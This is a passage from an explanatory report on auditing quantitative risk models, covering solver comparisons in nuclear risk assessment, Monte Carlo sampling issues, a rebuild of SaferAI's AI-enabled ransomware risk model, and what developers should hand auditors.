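All three gaps from 2023 are about as large as chance would produce between two runs of 1,000 draws each. If that was the sample size, the nearly perfect match in RiskSpectrum's mean was partly luck. GRS may instead have caused the gaps by correcting a mistake in the SAPHIRE model without mentioning it, but chance is the simpler explanation and fits all three statistics.

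The 2024 report's bad-weather case provides a further check. Bad weather slows the staff who have to work outdoors, and the probability of missing the leak rises to 0.0053 while its error factor falls to 10. The distribution is less lopsided, so the means should agree more closely, and they do, at 5.33 and 5.32 thousandths.

### How much of the model the match tested

The agreement does not justify Berchtold and colleagues' conclusion that pyRiskRobot transfers models without error. The SAPHIRE model has over 2,700 basic events in more than 800 fault trees, but only seven cut sets lead to flooding, and one of them accounts for nearly the whole result. The team also compared the probability of damage to the reactor core, which draws on many more of the fault trees, but in bad weather two cut sets account for 99.5% of that result. Hundreds of basic events could therefore have the wrong probability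 without noticeably changing either total.

The bad-weather run did test one of the manual steps. RiskSpectrum uses an exchange event to swap in the higher probability, while SAPHIRE relies on the team's extra gates to do this. If those gates had failed, the programs would still have agreed in normal weather, but SAPHIRE would have returned 1.70 in bad weather instead of 5.32. An auditor should therefore compare results with every important switch both on and off.

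Agreement between the two programs is also weak evidence that 0.00171 is a realistic probability. Berchtold and Eraerds built a third model in MCDET, a GRS program that simulates events and people's actions over time. Its preliminary result was about 0.000005, roughly 340 times lower. In the original model, a flood follows whenever the control room fails to recognise the leak, and the transfer carried this assumption into SAPHIRE. In the MCDET model, two operators go to look after such a failure and find the water, usually with enough time left to close the valve.

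### Seeds and sampling methods

The seed makes a Monte Carlo run repeatable in the program that produced it. It seldom helps in a different program, because programs turn seeds into random numbers in different ways. According to Smith and Wood, SAPHIRE multiplies the previous remainder, or the seed at the start, by 397,204,094, divides by 2,147,483,647 and keeps the new remainder. It then divides that remainder by 2,147,483,647 to get a random number between 0 and 1. With a seed of 1, the first random number is 0.185. Another well-known generator uses the same divisor but multiplies by 16,807, so the same seed gives 0.000008.

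Two programs with the same random number generator could still produce different samples. They may draw values for the basic events in a different order, or use different methods to turn a number between 0 and 1 into a lognormal value. Adding one event near the start of the model can shift every later draw. For a rerun, the auditor therefore needs the exact version of the program as well as the seed. For a requantification, it is more useful to run each program with ten different seeds and see whether the two sets of results overlap.

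The sampling method also affects how much noise a result contains. SAPHIRE offers ordinary Monte Carlo sampling and Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into equally probable slices and takes one value from each. In the manual's test on a two-component system, 50 Latin hypercube draws and 200 ordinary draws each gave a mean within about 0.1% of the exact value, but the median was 5% too high in the Latin hypercube run, compared with 2% in the ordinary run. The formula s/√n applies only to ordinary sampling, so an auditor needs to know which method was used to estimate the noise.

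Some programs estimate the noise themselves. RMC-TotalRisk, for example, estimates the standard error of the total risk, according to USACE RMC's *Risk Analysis Diagnostics*. An estimate from one short run can be too low if the distribution is very lopsided, because a run that misses the rare high values also underestimates the spread.

An auditor can remove sampling noise from the comparison by reusing the developer's draws. The developer exports the values that the program drew for every input, one row per draw, and the auditor solves the model with the same rows. The two results for each row must then match as closely as two point estimates would. If the rows match but the means from separate runs do not, the difference comes from the sampling.

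### Inputs that share a draw

If two programs disagree because one samples two inputs together and the other samples them separately, more draws will not remove the difference. In SAPHIRE the analyst controls this with a correlation class, a text label of up to 24 characters. Events with the same label receive the same value in each draw, and events without a label are sampled separately. If a translator leaves this field blank, every event in the translated model will be sampled separately.

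In the earlier example of two safeguards that both have to fail, losing the link cut the calculated risk by almost half. The loss can be much larger if the distribution is lopsided. With a shared uncertain probability q, the mean of q² is the square of q's mean plus q's variance, and with separate draws the variance drops out. For a lognormal, the shared mean is therefore e^(σ²) times the separate one:

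| Error factor | Shared mean divided by separate mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 72 |

These ratios ignore the limit of 1 on probabilities, and applying it would lower them, especially the last. Even so, an expert's uncertainty about an AI safeguard could easily have an error factor of 10. If a model requires two similar safeguards to fail and the developer sampled their failure probabilities together, an auditor who samples them separately will report a mean about seven times too low, even though the point estimates agree.

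The GRS transfer may have broken such links. In RiskSpectrum, several valves can take their failure probability from one parameter. Berchtold and colleagues found no way to recreate this automatically in SAPHIRE, so they copied the values into the individual events. They do not mention correlation classes, so the events may have been sampled separately. Separate sampling would lower the mean of each cut set with two failed valves by nearly 40%, but those cut sets are so improbable that the total would change by less than 0.03%. In a model where pairs of valves contributed most of the risk, the error could have been serious.

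### An order for the comparison

The comparison can follow the same order as the search for the cause of a mismatch, from the inputs to the final result, with a tolerance for each step. The tolerances below are suggested starting points for a requantification, not published standards:

| Step | What to compare | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numbers of gates and events, and each event's probability | None, apart from differences that the translation explains |
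| 2 | Minimal cut sets, or in a Bayesian network the probability of each variable without evidence | Same cut sets above a shared cut-off; probabilities equal to at least six digits |
| 3 | Point estimate | One unit in the last printed digit if both programs use the same formula |
| 4 | Mean and percentiles | Twice the standard error of the difference, with enough draws to keep that error below 3% |
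| 5 | Ranking of causes | Same order, ignoring causes whose contributions differ by less than 5% |
| 6 | Position relative to the decision limit | Same side of the limit |

If a step fails, the auditor should find the reason before going on, since a later match could be a coincidence.

The counts in the first step can differ without there being an error. SAPHIRE stores house events as basic events, and it can also use a basic event as a template from which others copy their data. In Smith and Wood's example, 20 valves share one template, so the database contains 21 basic events where an auditor might expect 20.

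If the tolerance is zero, rounding alone can make a point estimate fail. The seven cut sets in the 2024 report add up to 0.0017055, which rounds to 0.00171, but the report's summary gives 0.00170. When solvers use different formulas to combine cut sets, the auditor should instead calculate in advance how much the results ought to differ and check that they differ by that amount.

The tolerance for the mean and percentiles needs a minimum number of draws. Otherwise a developer could pass by sampling less, because with 100 draws almost any two results lie within twice the standard error. A run needs (ratio/r)² draws to reduce the standard error of one mean to a fraction r of the mean, where the ratio is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A standard error of 2% therefore takes 90,000 draws for the flooding model, which has a ratio of about 6, but only 2,500 for an input with a ratio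 of 1.

Rankings can differ for trivial reasons. Four of the seven flooding cut sets have exactly the same probability, and RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE list them in different orders. Some measures of importance also exaggerate small differences. If an event contributes 99.6% of the risk, eliminating it would reduce the risk by a factor of 250, and if it contributes 99.7%, by a factor of 333. The contributions are nearly identical, but the factors differ by a third, so it is safer to compare the contributions.

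### Results close to a decision limit

Suppose a regulator accepted the plant only if the 95th percentile of the flooding probability was below 0.006. The plant would pass with RiskSpectrum's 2023 result of 0.00590 but fail with its 2024 result of 0.00601. These figures differ by less than 2%, well within any reasonable tolerance for a percentile. The 95th percentile of the dominant input, calculated exactly, is about 0.00601, so the plant would have passed in 2023 because of sampling error.

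Suppose the limit were a mean of 0.01. Both 2023 means would pass easily despite the 25% gap between them, and so would the MCDET result, which is hundreds of times lower. The auditor should still look for the cause of such differences, since the next model may be closer to its limit, but the decision need not wait until the cause is found. If the limit were 0.002, the same 25% gap would determine whether the model passed.

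The regulator should therefore also say in advance what happens when the limit falls within the tolerance around either result, and the sensible choice is to treat the outcome as undecided. If sampling noise is responsible, more draws will show which side of the limit the model's result is on. They would not make the 0.006 decision a good one, though, because the whole result depends on one estimate of human error. That estimate has an error factor of 30, which means the analysts consider values up to 30 times above or below its median plausible. When a plant is that close to the limit, the regulator would learn more by asking where the estimate came from than by running another million draws.

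## Could an outsider rerun the AI risk models published so far?

The best test case is a set of nine cyber risk models from SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them in enough detail for an outsider to start rebuilding it. The rebuild reproduces the paper's hand calculation of the risk without AI, but it cannot exactly reproduce the simulated risk with AI, because that depends on individual estimates that are not in the paper.

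The nine scenarios range from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a state agency that steals weapons designs. The detailed one is a ransomware attack. A criminal group of about ten people, with about $1 million in resources, breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in a public-facing web application. It copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

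### How benchmark scores become risk estimates

The ransomware model multiplies the four factors of SaferAI's general method: the number of groups, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. To succeed, an attacker has to complete a series of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics.

SaferAI first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using police and industry reports. It then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Each factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks, such as BountyBench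 for the chance of breaking in and Cybench for the cost of recovery.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and revise them. In each round, every expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of task difficulty. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range.

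This took so much of the experts' time that SaferAI used the human panel only for the ransomware model. For all nine models, it also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, play five invented experts, such as a malware specialist and a threat intelligence analyst. The prompt described the expert, the estimate without AI and the benchmark task, then set out a series of reasoning steps for the language model to follow. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

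A program then fits a distribution to every estimate. It uses a beta distribution for probabilities, since that stays between 0 and 1, and a PERT distribution for quantities. A PERT distribution is a beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum, a, to a maximum, b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value.

In each round of Monte Carlo sampling, the program picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps each expert's high or low estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups making 100 attempts each and another expects 40 groups making 400 each. Sampling one expert at a time gives an average of 8,500 total attempts. Choosing an expert separately for each factor would give an average of 25 × 250 = 6,250, or 26% fewer.

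SaferAI represents all this as a Bayesian network whose first nodes are the benchmark scores. The network is meant to calculate forwards, from a score to the resulting harm. Murray and colleagues warn that it cannot be used to answer some questions one might ask of a Bayesian network, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that another did.

### What an auditor receives

The table lists what a rerun of the ransomware model would need and what Murray and colleagues provide:

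| Needed | Published |
|---|---|
| Structure | The steps, the rule that all of them must succeed, and a diagram of the network |
| Inputs without AI | A 5th percentile, most likely value and 95th percentile for every factor |
| Inputs with AI | Percentiles pooled across the five simulated experts, for two levels of AI capability |
| Distributions | The types (beta and PERT), without the fitted parameters |
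| Software and version | None found |
| Code | In 2025, a promise to publish the code and prompts for the simulated experts "in the near future" |
| Seed | None found |
| Reference results | A hand calculation without AI, and simulated percentiles with AI |
| Licence to reuse the model | None found |

With only this material, an auditor can do part of a rebuild, but neither a rerun nor a full requantification.

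The structure itself should cause little trouble. An attack in which every step must succeed has a single minimal cut set, so the usual formulas for combining cut sets all give the same answer, and a spreadsheet is enough to calculate it.

### Rebuilding the risk without AI

The most likely values for the nine uncertain steps, from breaking in to encrypting the data, give a success probability of:

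0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.0639

This matches the published success rate of 6.4% per attempt. At that rate, 10 groups making 200 attempts each per year, with damage of $815,000 per success, would cause about $104 million in damage a year. Murray and colleagues report $102 million because they rounded the damage per success to $0.8 million.

The written description is good enough for this part, but it is easy to misread. Its list of probabilities ends with a 30% chance that the victim pays. The calculation above leaves this out because the average ransom of $165,000 already includes it (0.3 times a typical payment of $550,000). An auditor who multiplied by every probability in the list would count the 30% twice and get about $31 million.

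The ransom figures in the simulated results with AI have a most likely value of about $627,000, which suggests that they exclude the chance of payment. The totals support this reading. At the lower of the two AI levels, the most likely yearly loss from ransoms is about 26% of the most likely loss from recovery costs. With the most likely inputs, this share would be about 30% if the program applied the chance of payment separately and 89% if it did not. So "ransom" apparently means the average over all successful attacks in one table and the average over those where the victim pays in another.

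A rebuild also exposes smaller inconsistencies. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues assume that 29% of attackers break in by exploiting a software flaw, but they use 32% to calculate the upper and lower limits. Using 29% for the upper limit would lower it only slightly, from 40 groups to about 36.

The number of attempts is derived circularly. One of the three calculations supporting it starts from about 35 successful attacks a year by a ten-person group and assumes that 10% of attempts succeed, which gives 350 attempts. Using the model's own success rate of 6.4% would give almost 550. Murray and colleagues settled on 200 after weighing all three calculations, so an auditor can't tell how much this change would have affected their choice.

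The $102 million is also the wrong figure for a simulation to match. The number of groups has a most likely value of 10 and a 95th percentile of 40. A PERT distribution that fits those two values runs from zero to about 70 and has a mean of about 18. Using that mean instead of 10 raises the expected damage by about 80%, with everything else unchanged. Murray and colleagues say that the $102 million comes from simple multiplication, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the average of their Monte Carlo runs.

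Anyone rerunning the model must also choose how to fit the distributions. The number of groups has a most likely value of 10 and a 5th percentile of 1, but no PERT distribution with that most likely value and no negative values can have a 5th percentile below about 2.9. For the step in which attackers run their code on the victim's computers, the lower, most likely and upper values are 20%, 50% and 90%. A beta distribution that peaks at 50% is symmetrical, so its mean is also 50%, while one that matches the lower and upper values has a mean of about 57%. The choice changes the expected damage by about 14%, and the description of the fitting procedure does not make clear which distribution is right.

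### Rebuilding the risk with AI

The auditor next has to translate an AI system's benchmark score into the hardest task it can solve. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of was five solved tasks. SaferAI ranks the tasks from easiest to hardest and adds up the ranks of the solved ones, which were 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, for a total of 113. The ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treats the system as if it had solved only the 14 easiest tasks.

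The rule works as described for the simulated experts, because they were asked about the 14th task. The human experts considered only five tasks, so the rule selects the hardest of those five that is easier than the 14th. Murray and colleagues choose a task called librechat and give its place as 13th, but their table puts it 16th. If the table is right, the rule selects a task called agentscope, in third place, and an auditor who followed the table would use estimates for a much less capable AI system.

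The paper publishes no further inputs. Its last table gives results from 100,000 Monte Carlo samples at two levels, which Murray and colleagues call "state of the art" (as of October 2025) and "saturated" (able to solve the hardest tasks in their selection). For each factor, it lists the 5th percentile, the most likely value and the 95th percentile across all five simulated experts. The table does not show which expert gave which estimate, so an auditor cannot sample one expert at a time.

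Multiplying the most likely values does not reproduce the published figure either. At the October 2025 level, it gives a success probability of 11%, while the published most likely value is 1.6%. Both figures are calculated correctly. They differ because multiplying the factors' most likely values does not generally give the most likely value of their product, and the difference is large when several factors have long tails.

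The same multiplication gives yearly damage of about $258 million, while the published most likely value is $103 million. That published value is almost identical to the hand-calculated $102 million without AI. The match is a coincidence because the two figures are different statistics, but an auditor could easily mistake it for a successful rebuild or conclude that AI adds nothing to the risk.

An outsider can roughly check the spread by assuming that the factors are independent and lognormal. For recovery costs, the factors' published percentiles then imply that the 95th percentile of yearly damage is about 200 times the 5th, which is reasonably close to the published ratio of 225. But the same assumptions put the middle of the range at $55 million instead of $92 million, probably because the success probability is a product of several probabilities, which has a longer tail towards zero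 than a lognormal distribution. The check can reveal a misplaced decimal point but not a modest error.

#### Two steps that may have changed places

Four steps offer a better test. SaferAI did not ask for new estimates where the probability without AI was already at least 85%, so the simulation should have used the original inputs. An auditor can compare them directly with the results, shown here as percentages at the October 2025 level:

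| Step | Inputs (5th, most likely, 95th) | Simulated results (5th, most likely, 95th) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the network | 70, 85, 95 | 71, 81, 88 |
| Collecting data | 75, 90, 95 | 75, 90, 95 |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 80, 90, 100 | 81, 93, 97 |
| Sending the data out | 70, 85, 90 | 73, 91, 97 |

The second row matches, but the third cannot match exactly because no beta distribution has a 95th percentile of 100%. The first and last rows would fit better if their results were exchanged. Somebody may have swapped the two steps, either in the simulation or in one of the tables, although an unusual fitting method could also explain the figures.

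Swapping the two probabilities would not change the total, because the model multiplies them. It would matter to a defender who wanted to know which step to make harder.

### Sampling again and producing the inputs again

Repeating the Monte Carlo sampling from fixed inputs is the easy kind of rerun. For this, SaferAI would need to release each expert's estimates and the program that fits and samples the distributions. The five simulated experts' estimates for ten factors at ten task levels total 500, which would fit in a small spreadsheet. With that spreadsheet, an auditor could also calculate the risk for AI systems between the two published levels.

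The random seed matters much less. The published spread implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 times the mean, so 100,000 draws give a standard error of roughly 1% of the mean, far smaller than the 26% difference that can come from mixing up the experts. An auditor who could ask for only one missing item should ask for the experts' individual estimates.

Producing the inputs again is much harder. The nine human experts can't repeat the exercise afresh because they have read one another's arguments and may remember their answers. The world has also changed since they answered. A different panel would provide separate estimates, which would be useful but would not be a rerun.

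The result may depend heavily on who joins the panel. Suppose eight experts' estimates each imply $200 million in yearly damage and the ninth's imply $2 billion. With equal weights, the average is $400 million. Without the ninth expert, it is $200 million. Something similar may have happened with the human panel, because its average risk lay above the middle half of the results, as happens when a few very high values pull up an average. A second panel would also make different mistakes from the first. Murray and colleagues mention one expert who estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently ignoring the figure provided, and another who gave the same answer for every task level.

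A language model can be easier to consult again than a human expert, because the auditor doesn't have to schedule a session or rely on anyone's memory of the first one. But the same prompt can produce different numbers, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also change its settings, change the language model itself or eventually withdraw it. The auditor could then still repeat the sampling from saved answers, but could not check whether the original language model would give similar ones.

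The auditor also needs the exact prompts. SaferAI's description of the fifth simulated expert is headed "Security Software Developer", but the name below it is "Security Compliance Officer" and the background is in regulation. It is unclear which title the language model received, and a developer might judge an attack differently from a compliance officer.

The procedure for consulting the language model can vary too. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes a panel of simulated experts who share their reasons and revise their estimates. SaferAI tried a second round and dropped it because it hardly changed the quality of the estimates. An auditor who used several rounds because that is good practice would not be repeating SaferAI's procedure.

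Simulated experts have one advantage for an audit. While the language model is available, an auditor can ask each question 50 times in separate sessions and measure how much the answers vary. If they vary by 5%, a single round is probably enough. If they vary by a factor of three, the developer should report that variation as part of the uncertainty. To keep this check possible for years, a developer could use a language model with downloadable weights and archive a copy with the software that runs it.

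### How much human and simulated estimates differ

The ransomware model is the only one of the nine with estimates from both human and simulated experts. For probabilities, the simulated experts were on average within 6% of the human experts and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%.

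These differences multiply. If the simulated experts' figures for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were each 50% lower, the total would be one eighth as large. If each were 70% lower, the total would be about one thirty-seventh as large. This helps explain why Murray and colleagues found that the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

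The comparison is weakened by the two panels having considered different sets of tasks, so SaferAI's rule for October 2025 matches the AI system to different tasks in the two versions of the model. On Cybench, the fastest human team needed 11 minutes for the task in the human version and 43 minutes for the one in the simulated version. If the published comparison followed this rule, the human experts assumed a less capable system on that benchmark and still expected a larger increase in risk.

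The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the agreement may be genuine or that the five simulated experts may be too similar. The second explanation seems more likely, because all five are the same language model with different introductions. A narrow range of simulated answers is therefore weak evidence that the true value lies within it.

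The simulated experts sometimes expected a more capable AI system to help attackers less, even though the prompt said the system could also solve all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including faults in their own difficulty ranking. They claim only that the simulated and human estimates can be compared, not that the human estimates are correct.

The way simulated experts express uncertainty can reverse a result. In two of the nine models, large-company ransomware and state espionage, the calculated risk was lower with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues say this happened because the simulated experts thought such AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates.

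The ransomware model provides an example of the second cause. Without AI, the most likely number of groups is 10, but the mean is about 18 because the upper limit is so high. If a simulated expert raises the most likely number to 12 but gives a range of 8 to 18, the mean falls to about 12.5. The calculated risk then falls by almost a third, even though the expert believes that AI attracts more attackers. An auditor would have to compare the two ranges to find the problem.

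### Other models and the developers' own frameworks

Few other published models offer this much to rebuild. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm. It models worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread between computers and destroyed or locked data. It identifies the main bottleneck as developing "elite exploits", which attack widely used software, need no action from the user and give the attacker extensive control.

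A model with one dominant bottleneck needs a different audit from the ransomware model, where the number of groups, the attempts, the success rate and the damage all contribute to the risk. The auditor should first vary the estimate for developing such an exploit and see how much the result changes. If that estimate accounts for most of the risk, finding a second source for it is more useful than checking every other input.

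The companion methodology paper by Murray and colleagues reviews several related approaches, which raise different problems for an outsider. Rodriguez and colleagues based an analysis of AI-assisted cyber attacks on more than 12,000 real incidents, including some from Google's security teams. An outsider without access to that data could follow the method but not reproduce the inputs.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands instead of exact values. They multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Bands make small calculation errors harder to see but don't remove them. If one band ends at 0.01, results of 0.0099 and 0.0101 fall into different bands despite differing by only 2%, while 0.0011 and 0.0099 could share a band even though one is nine times the other.

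Halstead and Righetti estimated how the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would change if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering students to make a dangerous virus. An auditor could repeat the arithmetic, but hardly anyone could test the central assumption by experiment.

Companies that develop the most advanced AI have mostly published safety frameworks rather than risk models. According to the same methodology paper, these frameworks in December 2025 set thresholds for what an AI system can do, not for the risk it creates. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong forum post about the SaferAI work, cites an OpenAI threshold that depends on whether a model provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance". An outsider can repeat a capability test and dispute whether the assistance is meaningful, but neither produces a yearly probability of harm, so there is no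 risk calculation to requantify.

### Whether exact results matter when the inputs are guesses

At the October 2025 level, the ransomware model's 5th percentile for yearly damage is $9 million and its 95th percentile is $1.7 billion. Because the inputs leave the answer uncertain by a factor of about 200, a 5% difference between two programs may not matter.

A reader of the LessWrong post went further, guessing that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling it. In a reply quoted in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI accepted part of the criticism. It said that relying on only two cybersecurity benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation, and that some experts had doubted whether a given task was relevant to the step they had to estimate. SaferAI was working on adding other evidence, such as more realistic tests and incident records.

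Direct estimates give an auditor very little to check, although they could be more accurate than a model, and nobody has the data to rule that out. If one panel estimates $100 million and another estimates $1 billion, the auditor knows only that they disagree. With a model, each panel must estimate how many groups there will be, how often they attack and how often they succeed, and the auditor may find that the disagreement comes from one of these factors.

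Murray and colleagues make a similar argument for numbers in general. A prediction that damage will rise tenfold can be shown to be wrong if reported losses stay the same, whereas a prediction that it will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

Rerunning the model lets an auditor separate a dispute about inputs from a mistake in the calculation. Suppose a developer reports the ransomware risk without AI as $104 million and a critic reports $31 million. If both run the same inputs, they may discover that the critic counted the 30% chance of payment twice, not that they disagree about how capable criminals are. If the critic instead believes that attackers break in 80% of the time and not 60%, the same calculation gives $139 million, and the two can argue about the break-in rate alone.

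Calculation mistakes in these models can also change the result by much more than 5%. Using the most likely number of groups instead of the mean lowers the expected damage by almost half, and applying the chance of payment to the whole loss lowers it by 70%. These errors are about as large as the gaps between human and simulated estimates, but fixing them takes an afternoon rather than months of expert time.

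The history of nuclear power offers some evidence that a model with poor inputs can still rank the causes of accidents usefully. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, critics disputed the probabilities in WASH-1400, an early American study of reactor risk, but the study correctly drew attention to seemingly minor events. Four years later, the Three Mile Island accident developed from such events.

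SaferAI also recommends using its results for comparisons and priorities, but not yet for decisions that depend on exact values. However, comparisons also need correct calculations. AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the models, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges. A defender who ranked the nine scenarios by how much AI worsens them would have put those two at the bottom.

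## What an auditor should be given and what the rules require

Other developers may leave out different items than SaferAI did, and an auditor usually discovers that an item is missing only when a result fails to match. A developer can avoid most of these problems by preparing a complete package before the audit starts.

### The handover package

The table lists what belongs in the package, the failure each item prevents, and what the developer of the attack example would supply. It assumes that the developer used SCRAM and made B and C depend on one uncertain parameter, the attackers' skill.

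| Item | Failure it prevents | Attack example |
|---|---|---|
| Native model file | The auditor blames the developer for errors that a translator introduced | `attack.xml`, with "harm" as the top event |
| Export in an open format | Only owners of the developer's program can read the model | The same file, because SCRAM reads the Open-PSA format directly |
| Names and versions of all software | A newer solver gives a different answer | SCRAM 0.16.2 and the operating system |
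| Settings and cut-offs | The auditor's solver adds up overlapping cut sets and returns 0.640 | BDD algorithm, exact calculation, no cut-off |
| Input table with distributions and shared parameters | The auditor samples linked inputs separately | A = 0.6, D = 0.1, skill uniform from 0.3 to 0.7, B = skill, C = 0.8 × skill, with a source for each |
| Seed and number of draws | Nobody can tell sampling noise from an error | Seed 1, 10,000 draws |
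| Post-processing scripts | The solver's output does not match the published figure | A script that converts the yearly probability to a five-year one: 1 − (1 − 0.478)⁵ = 0.961 |
| Intermediate results | The auditor sees a mismatch but cannot locate it | Usable model 0.7, AI route 0.42, cut sets 0.3, 0.24 and 0.1 |
| Small test model with a known answer | The auditor mistakes a faulty installation for a faulty model | Two independent events with probability 0.5, joined by an OR gate: 0.75 |

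The developer should also state the final results. For the attack example, the point estimate is 0.478, the Monte Carlo mean is about 0.472, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.367 and 0.561. The mean is slightly lower than the point estimate because a high draw for skill makes B and C more likely to happen together, and when both happen, the second adds no harm. If the auditor's program omits the link between B and C, the mean rises to 0.478. With 10,000 draws the standard error is about 0.0006, so a gap of 0.006 is too large to be due to chance.

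The test model should cover every unusual feature of the real one. To test shared parameters, the developer can join two events with an AND gate and give both the same uncertain probability, uniform from 0 to 1. The gate's mean output probability should be one third, but a program that draws the two probabilities separately returns one quarter.

Post-processing scripts are easy to forget because they aren't part of the risk model. Without them, an auditor who gets 0.478 from the solver and finds "96%" in the developer's report could spend days searching the fault tree for a mistake when a script produced the difference.

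Before the handover, a colleague who did not build the model should run the package on a computer with none of the developer's other files, to catch failures the auditor would otherwise encounter.

### Version control

Developers revise risk models many times, and a published figure comes from one version. Version control software stores every version, with a record of who changed what and when. Git, the most widely used version control program, also calculates a hash, a string of characters that changes if anything in the files changes. A developer who prints the hash next to the published figure identifies the exact set of files behind it.

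The nuclear industry's standard for advanced reactors similarly requires developers to control their software and files "to ensure consistent and reproducible results" (quoted in Hamza, Tezbasaran and Diaconeasa, 2022, *Methodology and Demonstration of Git-Based Configuration Control in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*).

Git compares files line by line, so it works best on text. Most nuclear risk programs save binary files, and with those Git can report that a model changed but gives little help in finding what changed. Hamza and colleagues get around this by exporting SAPHIRE models as MAR-D text files before storing them. The attack example is already text. If somebody mistyped the probability of B, Git would show the old line with a minus sign and the new one with a plus sign:

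```diff
-    <define-basic-event name="B"><float value="0.5"/></define-basic-event>
+    <define-basic-event name="B"><float value="0.05"/></define-basic-event>
```

A reviewer will almost certainly notice the extra zero here. The only other sign is a fall in the probability of harm from 0.478 to 0.332, which could pass for an ordinary update. SAPHIRE can compare two projects itself, but Hamza and colleagues found that it lists only new, identical and changed events. It does not show deleted events or what changed within an event.

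They demonstrated their method on a small event tree for a leak of reactor coolant at the Oconee nuclear plant. Every system in the first version had the default failure probability of 1. They opened two branches, or separate working copies, one for entering better probabilities and the other for building the fault tree for the reactor shutdown system. When they merged the branches, Git flagged two different frequencies for the leak and required the user to choose one. The demonstration used only SAPHIRE. The paper's abstract also mentions CAFTA, but the main text leaves compatibility between the two programs for further investigation.

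Git flags a conflict when two people edit the same line, but it can't detect edits that conflict in meaning. Suppose a new filter halves the chance of bypassing the safeguards in the attack example. One analyst lowers B from 0.5 to 0.25. Another leaves B alone and adds the filter's failure as a separate event that must also occur. Either change alone gives a probability of harm of 0.397. If the changes were in different parts of the file, Git would merge both, and the merged model would count the filter twice, lowering the probability to 0.357.

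Vedros and colleagues propose checks that could catch this. Before anyone merged a change, a colleague would review it, the computer would run the complete model, and somebody would examine the effect on the results. Their repository would also hold the input data, solvers and automatic checks. This was a 2021 plan for nuclear plants, not a report on a working system.

An auditor can learn a lot from the version history. For example, if the developer lowered three probabilities in the week before submitting the result to a regulator, the auditor should ask why. But Git lets users rewrite history, so the record is stronger evidence if the developer gave an outsider each version's hash when that version was created.

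### Frozen software environments

Even if the model file stays the same, the software used to run it can change. For example, pgmpy began rescaling faulty probability tables. A list of version numbers helps, but the auditor may no longer be able to find or install the old versions.

A frozen environment is a saved copy of the solver with the libraries and settings it needs. The developer can save it as a container, which packages a program with everything it needs except the operating system's core, or as a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer. The auditor starts the copy and reruns the model without reassembling the software.

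A frozen copy only lets the auditor rerun the risk model. To requantify it, the auditor also needs the model and its inputs as ordinary files outside the container. The copy cannot include a language model that runs on another company's servers, so the developer should save the prompts and the language model's answers.

### Licences

Commercial software may not run from a frozen copy, because the licence may be valid only on the developer's computers. If the auditor does not own the program, there are three ways around the problem:

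- **A viewer** opens the model without solving it. The auditor can read the logic and inputs but cannot check the result.
- **A temporary licence** allows a full rerun, including runs with changed inputs. It has to include every module that the developer used, such as uncertainty analysis, and last long enough for follow-up questions.
- **An export** lets the auditor solve the model in a free program such as SCRAM, as far as the model survives the translation.

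Giving the auditor both a temporary software licence and an export of the model burdens the developer little more than giving either alone, and it lets the auditor distinguish translation errors from solver differences.

The risk model also needs a written licence that allows the auditor to copy it, translate it and publish the results of the audit. Without one, an auditor who calculates 0.521 where the developer published 0.478 may not be free to report the difference.

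### What the rules require

In AI legislation, "model" almost always means the AI model, so a right to evaluate a model is a right to test an AI system. It does not necessarily cover the files the developer used to calculate a probability of harm. None of the laws described here requires anyone to recalculate such a figure.

#### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

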